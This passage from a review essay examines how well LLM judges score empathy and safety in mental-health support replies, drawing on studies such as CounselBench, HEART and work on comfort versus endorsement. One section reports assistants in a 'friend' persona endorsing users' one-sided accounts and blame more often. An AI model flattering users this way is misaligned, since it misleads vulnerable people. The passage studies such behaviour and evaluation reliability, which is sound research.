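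Scores for single replies were much less accurate. Badawi and colleagues report each judge's mean squared error, apparently calculated reply by reply. For GPT-4o on empathy, it was 1.39. GPT-4o's average leniency of 0.817 points accounts for 0.67 of this (0.817²). The remaining 0.72 corresponds to a typical error of 0.85 points per reply (its square root), even after correcting for leniency. The same calculation gives typical errors of 0.88 to 0.90 points for the other judges on empathy.

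Claude had almost no average leniency on understanding because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its typical error there was 1.04 points, the largest of the four. Some of this error must come from the experts, who worked quickly and probably alone. But a developer who used one of these judges to choose between two replies, or to reward one, would rely on scores that are often a point away from an expert's.

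### Nine judges and a hundred professionals

A larger panel makes the human ratings in *CounselBench* more reliable. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 mental health professionals in the United States, most of them licensed counsellors, social workers or psychologists, to rate answers to 100 questions from the Counsel Chat forum. Each question had four answers of at most 250 words, one each from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a therapist on the forum. Five professionals rated each answer without knowing its source.

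The professionals agreed closely. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among several raters and equals 1 when they agree perfectly, was 0.83 for empathy and 0.82 for specificity. The three psychiatrists agreed far less about chatbot replies, perhaps because those replies varied less in quality.

Li, Yao and colleagues then had nine language models score the same answers using the same criteria. The table shows how far each model's scores exceeded the professionals', averaged over the four sources, and expresses that excess as a share of the gap between the professionals' average and 5. The professionals' averages were 3.27 for empathy and 3.72 for specificity.

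| Judge | Leniency, empathy | Share of room | Leniency, specificity | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1.5 | 86% | +0.9 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 | +1.5 | 86% | +0.7 | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 | +1.5 | 86% | +0.7 | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +1.2 | 70% | +0.5 | 43% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +1.0 | 55% | +0.5 | 39% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +0.8 | 44% | +0.1 | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.7 | 43% | +0.3 | 23% |
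| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.6 | 34% | +0.2 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | +0.1 | 6% | −0.4 | Stricter than the experts |

Every judge was more lenient on empathy than on specificity, and here the difference remains after correcting for room. This is better evidence than MentalAlign-70k for the suspicion that judges credit the look of empathy too easily. Judges also differed greatly. GPT-5, the newest of the nine, was barely lenient on empathy, so automated judging does not inevitably produce large overestimates.

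The criteria in the prompt make the result harder to interpret. The empathy criterion was how well a reply "appears to understand and show empathy", which combines substance and vocabulary in one score. The specificity criterion was how well the reply addressed the particular question or symptom, and a fairly generic answer can do that if it stays on topic.

A simple preference for warm phrases also doesn't explain which replies the judges treated more leniently. Every judge was more lenient on answers from Gemini and the therapists, which the professionals rated lowest for empathy (2.76 and 2.72), than on those from GPT-4 or Llama. One Gemini answer, which professionals called apathetic, told a divorced parent what a child's counsellor may not do and advised finding a new one, without acknowledging the parent's distress. A judge that simply counted kind phrases would have scored answers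 like this low.

Low scores leave more room for leniency, which explains part of this pattern. But GPT-5 shows the same pattern even though its averages were well below the ceiling. On empathy, it scored Gemini and the therapists about 0.4 points above the professionals' ratings, and GPT-4 and Llama slightly below them. The judges seem to have been poor at noticing when warmth was missing, which is a different fault from overvaluing it when it is present.

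### What drove the overall scores

CounselBench also includes an overall score, and one comparison suggests that empathy did not dominate that score. The professionals rated GPT-4's answers as significantly more empathetic than Gemini's (3.37 against 2.76) but gave the two almost the same overall score (3.28 against 3.26). All nine automated judges gave Gemini the higher overall score. Eight of them did so despite rating GPT-4 higher for empathy, though only slightly in some cases. The exception was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was scoring its own answers.

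All nine judges had also rated Gemini's answers as more specific, by between 0.26 and 0.73 points. About a third of the time, GPT-4 declined to answer and told the person to see a professional, and the judges may have marked it down for that. Either way, their overall scores favored the more specific model over the more empathetic one. This is evidence that a judge's overall score doesn't mostly reflect tone, although it comes from only two sources of answers.

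The judges preferred Gemini, while the professionals' overall scores for the two models did not differ significantly (p = 0.72). Li, Yao and colleagues overstate the disagreement when they treat this as a sharp departure from the professionals' ranking, because the judges did not reverse a preference that the professionals had shown.

GPT-5, which Li, Yao and colleagues single out as the judge whose preferences matched the experts', made a clearer ranking error. Its overall scores were the closest to the professionals' on average, only 0.05 points higher. But it ranked GPT-4 last, just below the therapists (3.10 against 3.17), while the professionals ranked the therapists last by a wide margin (2.60 against 3.28 for GPT-4).

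### Harm that the judges did not see

The judges' largest failures in CounselBench concerned safety. The professionals rated each answer's toxicity, which included dismissive or stigmatising language, from 1 (not toxic at all) to 5. Their average ratings ranged from 1.36 for Llama's answers to 2.56 for the therapists' answers. No judge gave any source an average above 1.05. The judges also gave nearly every answer full marks for factual accuracy.

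Li, Yao and colleagues next asked each judge to copy out any problematic sentences. They compared these sentences with those that at least two professionals had flagged.

| Problem | Sentences flagged by at least two professionals | Most found by any one judge |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic language | 111 | 3 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) |
| Factual errors | 102 | 46 (Gemini 1.5 Pro) |
| Advice that only a licensed professional should give | 61 | 17 (Llama 3.3) |

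The nine judges together had 999 chances to identify a sentence flagged for toxic language, and did so four times. Gemini 1.5 Pro's result for factual errors looks respectable only because of the 46 errors it found in the therapists' answers. It found none of the 27 errors in the language models' answers, including 11 in its own. GPT-5 found eight of the 27.

The professionals often disagreed about individual sentences too. At least one of them flagged 451 sentences as advice that only a licensed professional should give, but two or more flagged only 61 of these. When a judge missed such a sentence, it may therefore reflect a difference of opinion rather than an error. The toxicity result is harder to explain this way, since the judges missed almost everything that two or more professionals had flagged.

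How lenient judges are also depends on what they are asked. In a second experiment, ten professionals wrote 120 questions, each designed to provoke one of six faults, and practitioners checked 1,080 replies for the intended fault. Asked the same yes-or-no question, the best of eight automated judges reached an F1 score of only 0.50. GPT-4.1 was often stricter than the practitioners. It found unsupported assumptions in 80% of Llama 3.3's replies, while they found them in 25%.

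### Ten moments from real therapy

A study with a newer model and practising therapists also found that the automated judge inflated scores but preserved the ranking. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, took emotional moments from German therapy sessions and had GPT-5.2 write an alternative to the therapist's reply. Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, scored both replies from 1 to 7 without knowing their source. The automated judge, o3-mini, scored ten of the same pairs.

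| Reply and quality | Judge | Experts | Leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, overall | 6.65 | 5.30 | +1.35 |
| GPT-5.2, understanding | 6.60 | 5.45 | +1.15 |
| GPT-5.2, warmth and interpersonal skill | 6.50 | 5.23 | +1.27 |
| Therapist, overall | 4.47 | 3.52 | +0.95 |
| Therapist, understanding | 4.20 | 3.91 | +0.29 |
| Therapist, warmth and interpersonal skill | 4.40 | 3.49 | +0.91 |

The judge inflated scores for understanding and warmth by similar amounts when rating GPT-5.2's replies, but inflated warmth more than understanding when rating the therapists' replies. With only ten pairs, neither pattern is firm. The judge also gave all ten of GPT-5.2's replies a perfect 7 for containing nothing counterproductive, while the experts' average was 5.10. This resembles the failure of automated judges to detect harm in CounselBench.

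Kamber and colleagues call the judge a reliable proxy for ranking, citing rank correlations with the experts of 0.86 for understanding and 0.81 for interpersonal skill. These correlations probably cover all twenty replies together, and if so, they are less impressive than they look. If the judge and the experts both ranked every AI reply above every therapist reply, but otherwise ordered the replies at random, the expected correlation would still be 0.75. Most of the reported agreement could therefore come from telling the two sources apart, which is easy because the AI replies are much longer. Across the full set of 320 moments, GPT-5.2's replies averaged 84 words and the therapists' 30.

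### Broad criteria and unstated meanings

*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a 2026 study of replies to people with psychosis, describes an earlier evaluation of mental health replies in which automated judges and human raters agreed very little. It suggests the ten-point scale and overly broad criteria as possible reasons.

Narrower criteria can at least separate warmth from accuracy. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of Japanese dialogues for people living with chronic illness and uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to score model-written dialogues on seven criteria. Two of these are "general empathy", which covers how warmly a reply acknowledges and validates the patient's feelings, and "emotion-specific empathy", which covers whether the reply identifies the patient's exact emotion and responds to it.

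In one example that she and her colleagues label "mis-attuned empathy", a patient says angrily that the doctor does not care about their suffering, and the supporter replies, "I can only imagine how sad and lonely you must feel." The reply is kind and names a feeling, so it could score well for general empathy, but it names sadness and loneliness when the patient is angry.

Judges may also miss what a person implies. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), an automated judge labelled replies to messages from American teenagers about mental health, and its labels matched an expert's on 77% of 30 sampled items. In most of the disagreements, the expert had inferred a meaning that the words did not state. With so few items, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The kind of disagreement is more informative than the rate, because understanding someone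 in distress often depends on what they leave unsaid.

### Choosing between two replies

A forced choice removes the problem of leniency, since a judge that adds a point to every reply's score must still pick one. In *HEART* (2026), people and automated judges read 300 emotional support dialogues, 20 of which featured an angry or resistant person, and chose between two possible next replies for each. Five people judged each pair, and the automated judges came from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families.

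Judges agreed with people on 78.7% of 1,125 pairs, and people agreed with one another on 79.5%. Guessing between two options would give about 50%. The judges may have been as good as another person, but that depends on how the researchers calculated the two figures, which the paper does not make entirely clear. Its methods section compares the judges with the majority choice of the human raters, which is easier to match than an individual's choice. If the 79.5% describes agreement between two individual raters, a typical person would match the majority of five others on between 79.5% and 87% of pairs, depending on how the disagreements were spread.

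Agreement fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs. The researchers classed a pair as ambiguous when the five people had no clear consensus and the judges' own scores were mixed, so some of this drop follows from the definition. The paper reports that when judges and people disagreed, judges were more likely to favour warm replies that were not specific to the dialogue, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough."

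This is the most direct description so far of a judge preferring vocabulary to substance, but *HEART* does not report how often it happened or how often judges erred in the other direction. The preference is surprising because the judges' rubric favoured replies that track the details of the conversation over generic reassurance.

According to the main text, the human raters saw no rubric and chose the reply that best continued the conversation in a natural and empathic way, but a figure caption says they did use the rubric. If the main text is right, some disagreements between the raters and the judges may reflect their different instructions rather than the judges' preferences.

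Hippocratic AI, which makes healthcare assistants, ran the study with researchers from three universities. Its own model, Polaris 4.0, came second on the resulting leaderboard, just behind GPT-5, and the paper promotes the model's speed. The company therefore has an interest in readers trusting the judges. That is a reason to want an independent replication, though it does not make the agreement figures wrong.

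### Judges that share their mistakes

The judges in HEART agreed with one another on 85.9% of pairs, more often than they agreed with people. Two judges who each matched people 78.7% of the time and made their errors independently would agree on only about 66% of pairs (0.787² + 0.213²). Agreement of 85.9% implies that when one judge differs from the human choice, a second does too about two times in three. Similar training or the shared rubric could explain this.

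A vote among several judges would do little to correct errors they share. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues against averaging on related grounds. It compared three frontier models as judges of mental health conversations against a psychologist's ratings and found none of them reliable for grading safety. Panels can work elsewhere. The psychosis study's review of earlier work cites a panel of three models that agreed with clinicians on medical tasks better than clinicians agreed with one another.

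Madani and Srihari (2025) reported higher agreement than HEART did. Their *ESC-Judge* compares two assistants after each has talked to the same simulated person. The judge chooses the better one on specific counselling skills, grouped under exploring the problem, gaining insight and taking action. It matched annotators with PhD-level training on 85% of the exploring choices, 83% of the insight choices and 86% of the action choices. The more specific questions may have helped, and so may the longer conversations, which give a judge more evidence than a single reply.

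## Judges asked about specific behaviours

ESC-Judge got high agreement with trained annotators by asking about particular counselling skills. Other studies go further and ask the judge whether the supporter asked a question, gave advice or took the person's side, instead of how empathetic the reply is. These studies are the best evidence for automated judges.

### Twenty-one questions about 200 conversations

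Kumar and colleagues sampled 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four datasets, in which a person offers support to someone describing a problem. Each dataset has its own framework, a fixed set of questions for raters.

- Empathetic Dialogues has three questions, on empathy, relevance and fluency.
- EPITOME has three, one for each of its mechanisms of empathy.
- Perceived Empathy has nine. Six ask how the reply would make the person feel, for instance understood or cared for, and the rest ask about emotional support, practical advice and effort.
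- Lend an Ear, which Kumar and colleagues devised, has six. Three concern things a supporter should do (validate emotions, encourage elaboration, demonstrate understanding) and three concern things to avoid (unsolicited advice, shifting the focus to oneself, dismissing emotions).

Three of the paper's authors served as the experts. Two are senior professors of communication, and the third is a junior scholar who trained with one of them. Each gave 1,050 ratings, one for every question about every conversation. Lay raters recruited online had answered the same questions.

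The automated judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though most of the published results concern Gemini. Each prompt contained a guide to empathic communication, three example conversations with the experts' scores, and one question to answer with a number.

The median quadratic kappa across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the median of the three experts' ratings, and 0.33 between the lay raters and that same median. The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the lay raters, but its table of results supports 0.33. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in February 2026. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as human experts.

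"Almost" is the right word, because 0.60 and 0.58 are not directly comparable. The experts' figure compares one person with another. Gemini's compares it with the middle of three ratings, which is easier to match, as with the majority choices in HEART. If kappa behaved like an ordinary correlation, a fourth expert who agreed with each of the three at 0.58 would agree with their average at about 0.68:

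$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}} = \frac{0.58}{\sqrt{0.72}} \approx 0.68$$

A supplementary table covering all three models also gives lower figures. When the prompt included the scored examples, the median across the 21 questions was 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's two medians may differ because the supplement compares Gemini with individual experts. If so, 0.53 is the figure to compare with the experts' 0.58.

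Some of the 21 questions also overlap. The experts' ratings on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions were so similar that each question added little information to the others. Experts who thought a reply would make a person feel validated nearly always thought it would make them feel affirmed and accepted too.

### Where the experts agreed

The table shows ten of the questions. The first column of figures gives the median across the three pairs of experts, and the other two compare Gemini and the lay raters with the median expert rating.

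| Question | Experts with one another | Gemini with experts | Lay raters with experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical advice (Perceived Empathy) | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Explorations (EPITOME) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Self-oriented (Lend an Ear) | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Encouraging elaboration (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Advice giving (Lend an Ear) | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Empathy (Empathetic Dialogues) | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
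| Dismissing emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Demonstrating understanding (Lend an Ear) | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Validating emotions (Lend an Ear) | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Experts and Gemini both did well on behaviours that are visible in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. The same pattern appears within Perceived Empathy, which asks different questions about the same conversations. Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.70 to 0.75 on what the responder did (gave advice, gave emotional support, made an effort), but 0.45 to 0.63 on how the reply would make the person feel.

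The experts agreed much less about understanding. On "Interpretations", the question of whether a reply communicates an understanding of the person's feelings and experiences, one pair agreed at 0.62 and the other two at only 0.26 and 0.29. One expert evidently read the question differently from the other two. The median rating tends to follow the two who agree, so Gemini's 0.59 means it matched their reading about as well as they matched each other.

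That is a respectable result for Gemini, but it is weak validation, because the check is only as reliable as the standard Gemini was compared with. The "Empathy" question, despite its name, asks whether the responses showed an understanding of the person's feelings. The experts agreed on it moderately well, and Gemini fell clearly short of them. The validation of automated judges is therefore strongest for behaviours that a reader can point to in the wording, and weakest for whether a reply understands the person.

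Gemini's worst result was on dismissing emotions. In the supplementary table, no model's kappa exceeded 0.14 on this question. Kappa can be erratic when a behaviour is rare, but the experts scored between 0.35 and 0.51 on the same conversations. The result also fits with CounselBench, where judges missed nearly all the dismissive or stigmatising sentences that professionals had flagged.

Dismissal can sound friendly, which makes it easy to mistake for support. In one conversation, the supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as one everybody has, but one lay rater marked it as validating and another as demonstrating understanding. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one lay rater saw validation or understanding. The experts never disagreed with each other in this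 way.

*Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) later used the same six Lend an Ear questions, including the one about dismissal. In its experiment, 968 people practised supporting a simulated person, and an automated judge scored all 2,904 conversations. Participants who received feedback from an AI coach improved on every behaviour, by 0.22 to 0.59 standard deviations. Independent raters, who chose the more empathic of two conversations, also tended to favour the changes the judge had rewarded. This suggests the judge's scores track something people notice, but it doesn't separately validate the dismissal score.

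### Limits of the expert standard

The guide in the judge's prompt recommends some of the vocabulary of empathy. It advises supporters to reflect the person's emotion before offering solutions, for example with "That sounds really tough". It also recommends repeating the person's own words and asking open questions, which are harder to do without reading the message. But a judge's agreement with the experts under this guide doesn't show that it can tell stock phrases from understanding.

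People also wrote all the supportive messages in the sample. Many were clumsy, brief or full of advice, so much of a judge's agreement could come from separating attentive replies from careless ones. This study did not test the harder task of comparing fluent AI replies that all sound caring.

In Perceived Empathy, the people who needed support had also rated the replies on six of the questions. Their ratings agreed with the lay raters' at a median of 0.33 and with the experts' at only 0.11. Kumar and colleagues suggest that both the support-seekers and the lay raters may have been generous, since the support-seekers mostly used the top three points of a seven-point scale. Even so, a judge that matches these experts may be poor at predicting who will feel understood.

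### What agreement on EPITOME means

Agreement on EPITOME depends heavily on training. Sharma and colleagues trained eight online workers through phone calls and feedback on 50 to 100 practice posts, and the workers' average pairwise kappa was 0.69. Kumar and colleagues' experts received only a brief overview and agreed less. Kumar and colleagues report an average of 0.46 on EPITOME, although the pairwise figures in their table average 0.55.

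The trained workers had learned a shared convention that differed from the experts'. In Kumar and colleagues' sample, the workers found strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations, and the experts in 20%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the workers lacked nuance or paid too little attention to context.

The scheme may be a better explanation. It counts a reply as a strong interpretation if the reply names a feeling or describes a similar experience. One worker justified a "strong" label with the sentence "I reconnected with an old friend", which the experts didn't regard as a statement about feelings, but a personal story of that kind can qualify under the original rules. Annotators also rarely used the weak level. Of the 3,081 Reddit replies in the original dataset, they labelled 1,321 as strong interpretations and 115 as weak ones, so in practice the question was close to a yes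 or no.

Trained raters and an automated judge can agree well about interpretations when they share a definition. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to apply EPITOME to transcripts of real therapy, and checked each mechanism on 50 utterances against three trained students. The ICC between model and students was 0.75 for interpretations, 0.73 for explorations and 0.60 for emotional reactions, almost the reverse of the order the experts' disagreements would suggest.

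Those ICCs are for averaged ratings, which are more reliable than one person's. The students' own ICC for interpretations was 0.76 for averaged ratings, or about 0.52 for a single student. That is still higher than the agreement between most pairs of Kumar and colleagues' experts. But the students were not clinicians, and their agreement was only about whether an utterance counted as an interpretation, not whether it was right about the client.

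A model can reach high agreement without using the message that the reply answers. Lahnala and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, which found that models scoring empathy tended to ignore what the support-seeker had said. The judges in these studies are newer than that finding and may behave differently. But a judge can mostly answer questions such as "Did the supporter give advice?" from the reply alone, so good results on them are weak evidence that it compares the reply with the message.

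### Comfort and endorsement as separate scores

Endorsement is a better test of specific questions, because a reply can endorse someone's account in the same tone it uses to comfort them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) worked with a clinical psychologist to define nine behaviours, then grouped them by which ones tended to occur together in AI replies.

| Group | Behaviours |
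|---|---|
| Soothe | Validating feelings; calming the person; affirming their worth |
| Reframe | Offering another interpretation; explaining a psychological process or pattern; contradicting the person's view of who is to blame |
| Endorse | Agreeing about who is to blame; stating the person's assumptions as fact; raising the emotional intensity |

For each behaviour, the judge first decides whether the reply contains it. If so, the judge rates its severity from 1 to 4, and otherwise the score is 0. A group's score is the average score of its three behaviours.

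Adding "Your sister was completely wrong to say that" to the warm, generic reply about the father in the care home introduces one Endorse behaviour, agreeing about who is to blame. Its severity is 3, the level for emphatic condemnation of an act. Condemning the sister's character would earn a 4. If the other two Endorse behaviours are absent, the group score is (3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1. The existing sentence "whatever you are feeling right now is completely valid" counts towards Soothe only.

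Asking whether a behaviour is present before rating its strength avoids a problem with weighted kappa, which becomes unstable when nearly every reply scores 0. It also separates disagreements about whether the behaviour occurred from disagreements about how strong it was. The judge's instructions also state that length does not determine the score and that a gentle sentence can still carry a strong moral verdict.

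However, the rubric's lowest severity score, 1, covers some replies that don't contain the behaviour. The judge is supposed to give a severity only when the behaviour is present, but for agreement about blame, a 1 means that the reply doesn't agree at all. For assumptions stated as fact, a 1 covers replies that repeat the person's interpretation but attribute it to them. In the prompt's sample output, the answer is "yes" and the severity is 1. Chi and colleagues' estimates of how many replies contained each Endorse behaviour, from 19% to 40%, may therefore be too high. The severity scores are less affected, because a mistaken "yes" of this kind adds only one point.

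### Friends and therapists

Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from Reddit forums for venting and for advice, and had GPT-5.6 answer each one three times, once with no special instructions, once after being told it was a close friend of the poster, and once after being told it was the poster's therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 scored the replies, and 8,930 received usable scores from both.

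| Change from the default reply, in standard deviations | Friend | Therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Soothe | +0.35 | +0.48 |
| Reframe | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| Endorse | +0.21 | −0.10 |

Both personas made the replies more comforting, but the "friend" increased endorsement while the "therapist" reduced it. The friend's replies stated the poster's assumptions as fact 13 percentage points more often than the therapist's, and agreed with the poster about blame 7 points more often. They were no more likely to raise the emotional intensity, so the extra endorsement was worded fairly calmly.

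After Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, the gap between friend and therapist on Endorse grew from 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations, so length doesn't explain it. The gap on Soothe was no longer reliable. Across all the replies, the correlation between Soothe and Endorse was only 0.04, which means that how comforting a reply is barely predicts whether it takes the person's side. A single score for supportiveness would not distinguish the two.

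These are moderate shifts in what the replies say, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how they affect anyone's emotions. Endorsement can also be appropriate, because someone who has been treated badly may need to hear that they were, and a reply that refuses to say so can seem evasive. It becomes risky when the assistant has heard only one side of a quarrel and treats it as fact.

### A small validation sample

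To check the judges, two raters from a university's professional counselling programme scored 60 of the replies without knowing the persona or the judges' scores. The table gives quadratic kappas. The lay raters took part in a separate study.

| Comparison | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two trained raters with each other | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Qwen with the trained raters' average | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
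| Claude with the trained raters' average | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Lay raters' average with the trained raters' average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The judges' agreement was similar for all three groups of behaviours. For Endorse, it was higher than one would predict for a third trained rater. By the same reasoning as before, someone who agreed with each of the two raters at 0.40 would agree with their average at about 0.48. But the 95% confidence interval for the 0.40 runs from 0.04 to 0.64, so this prediction is least certain for the behaviour that matters most to the paper's argument. Chi and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that judges outperform people.

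The choice of replies probably raised agreement too. Chi and colleagues selected them using Qwen's own Endorse scores so that the sample included both high and low levels of endorsement. A wide spread tends to raise kappa, so agreement on ordinary replies may be lower. An earlier robustness check gives weak evidence of this, since Qwen and GPT-5.3 agreed at 0.62 overall on whether replies stated assumptions as fact, but at only 0.36 for replies written in the therapist persona.

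The two judges also agreed with each other on Endorse (0.75) more closely than either did with the trained raters. As in HEART, some of that extra agreement may be shared mistakes.

### What lay raters missed

In the lay study, 94 American adults each read one post and its three replies. They scored the same nine behaviours in simplified form and rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4. About three people rated each reply.

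In Chi and colleagues' study, both trained raters found an Endorse behaviour in 30 cases. A majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of these, or 60% (confidence interval 42% to 75%). When both trained raters agreed that the behaviour was absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay majority therefore missed endorsement more often than it saw endorsement where there was none. Individual lay raters barely agreed with one another about it (an ICC of 0.08).

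Their ratings of helpfulness were also nearly the same for every persona: 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot in evaluations based on users' preferences. If they are right, a reward model trained on such preferences would probably not learn to score an endorsing reply below one that only comforts.

The evidence for the blind spot is only suggestive. Lay raters also missed a third of the Reframe behaviours, so endorsement was only slightly harder for them to spot. Chi and colleagues report no matching detection rate for the automated judges, so the 60% can't be compared directly with a judge's performance. The personas differed in endorsement by only about a third of a standard deviation, which might not change helpfulness ratings even among people who noticed the difference. Comparing the ratings of individual replies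 with and without endorsement would be a more direct test.

### How the question changes the result

These findings are compatible with the large overestimates of empathy in MentalAlign-70k and CounselBench, because a judge asked for an overall empathy score has to decide which features count, how much each one matters and how good a reply must be to earn a 5. Leniency in any of these decisions raises the score. A specific question such as "Did the supporter ask questions?" settles the first two, and scored examples help with the third. Some leniency remains even then. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the models' ratings typically fell between those of the experts and those of the more generous lay raters.

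*Rubrics Carry the Standard* tested the effect of the question more directly, though outside mental health, by having judges decide whether reports were acceptable. When judges gave a free-form verdict, they passed every correct report, but also between 75% and 100% of reports that had left out a finding. With six hand-written checks, they caught every flaw and still passed about 96% of the correct reports. Results changed little whether the judge saw the checks as a list, read them as a paragraph or scored each from 1 to 5, so the improvement came from the content of the checks.

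Specific questions can also be too strict. In the same experiment, a full list of automatically generated checks passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports, and the first four checks alone passed 20.8%. In mental health, CounselBench found that judges answering yes-or-no questions about particular faults were sometimes much harsher than practitioners.

Asking judges for evidence can make a question clearer. In *Rolling With Resistance*, Chen, Shen and Tang (2026) had two automated judges decide whether a counsellor's reply kept the conversation directed towards change. The judges' kappa rose from 0.33 with the original wording to 0.60 when the rubric required them to quote the words that did so. This figure measures agreement between the judges, not their agreement with people. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics increased consensus among judges but not their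 agreement with humans.

The wording of the question probably doesn't explain all of the improvement. Kumar and colleagues' judges saw scored examples and rated messages written by people, whereas the judges in MentalAlign-70k mostly rated AI replies. No study described so far has asked the same judge to rate the same replies for both overall empathy and specific behaviours, with experts doing the same. The size of the improvement due to the wording alone is therefore unknown.

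Specific questions would at least show the trade-off between the care-home replies. The warm reply would score well on validating emotions and poorly on encouraging elaboration, and the plain reply would do the opposite. The scores would not show whether the sister's remark is what keeps this person in the car, because hardly any of the 30 questions in the two main studies are about whether a reply is right about the person. The closest is the lowest level of Chi and colleagues' scale for validating feelings, which mentions recognising emotions inaccurately.

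## Tests that swap a substantive reply for a warm but empty one

A swap test compares a judge's scores for a substantive reply and for a version that keeps the warmth but removes the substance. This shows how the score changes when the substance is gone, whereas good agreement on specific behaviours shows only that the judge can recognise a question or a piece of advice.

### Why pairs show more than averages

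A reward model may give warm replies higher average scores than plain ones for reasons other than their warmth. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the negative replies also happen to have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing the average rewards of positive and negative replies would mix the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos, and could show a large effect of sentiment even if the model ignores sentiment. More data would not help, because the larger dataset would contain the same mixture.

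A matched pair removes the mixture. If two replies to the same message differ only in warmth, a consistent difference between their scores must come from the warmth. Averaged over many messages, this difference is the causal effect of warmth on the score:

$$\text{Effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y_{\text{warm}}) - R(x, y_{\text{plain}})\right]$$

Here $x$ is the person's message, $y$ is a reply and $R$ is the score.

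Adding more judges does not remove the need to compare paired replies. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove this for a simple model in which each judge's score is a weighted sum of a reply's quality and some irrelevant feature, such as its length. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, swapping the labels "quality" and "irrelevant feature" leaves the overall pattern of scores unchanged, so even an unlimited number of scores can't reveal which of the two the judges are agreeing about. Editing a reply to change only the irrelevant feature can reveal this, because subtracting the score before the edit from the score after it cancels out quality and leaves the judges' reaction to the feature, plus some noise.

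The two texts in a good pair share most of their features. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), a collection of short emotional stories, pairs each story with a neutral version that keeps the characters, setting, sentence structure and approximate word count. In one story, a man finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form, and the neutral version has the same scene without the betrayal.

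Language models often write the edited versions, and they tend to change more than they should. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else it had been told to change. They therefore rewrite each reply twice and compare the two rewrites. Suppose a plain reply with a typo scores 5, its warm rewrite, with the typo corrected, scores 7, and a plain rewrite of that warm version scores 6. Warmth accounts for only one of the two points the first rewrite gained, and the correction accounts for the other.

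This method cancels only the changes that a rewriter makes both when adding warmth and when removing it. If the rewriter lengthens replies when it adds warmth and shortens them when it removes warmth, the method can't separate the effects of length and warmth.

Judges' scores can also move the wrong way, so a swap test should report how many scores rose as well as how many fell. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had a small model, Mistral-7B, write pairs of replies, one that satisfied a rubric and one that violated it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then judged each reply separately. Its verdict changed as intended in 37.7% of 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. Both models are old, so current judges should do better, and some of the pairs may have been poor despite a manual check.

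### A score with a direction

EMPA, a framework from March 2026, tests how well assistants support simulated people. One language model plays a person described on a "persona card", the assistant replies, and an automated judge rates the replies at regular intervals. The card describes the kind of empathy the person wants and what would annoy them. One card is for a 23-year-old who has quit her job to study for a graduate entrance exam. She wants someone to recognise why she took the risk, doesn't much need study tips, and is irritated by slogans such as "Hard work always pays off."

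The judge first reads the card and rates the person's needs on three axes: cognitive (being understood), affective (having their emotions recognised) and proactive (feeling able to act). As the conversation proceeds, the judge rates progress and regression separately on each axis. Progress adds 0, 1 or 3 points. Regression subtracts 0, 2 or 4 points on the cognitive axis, and 0, 2 or 5 on the other two.

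The net points on the three axes form a vector, $v$, which one can picture as an arrow showing what the reply did. The person's needs form a second arrow. EMPA's score for the reply is:

$$\Delta E = \lVert v \rVert \cos\theta$$

The first term, $\lVert v \rVert$, is the length of the reply's arrow, or its strength. The cosine of $\theta$, the angle between the two arrows, is 1 when the reply does exactly what the person needs, 0 when it does something unrelated, and −1 when it does the opposite.

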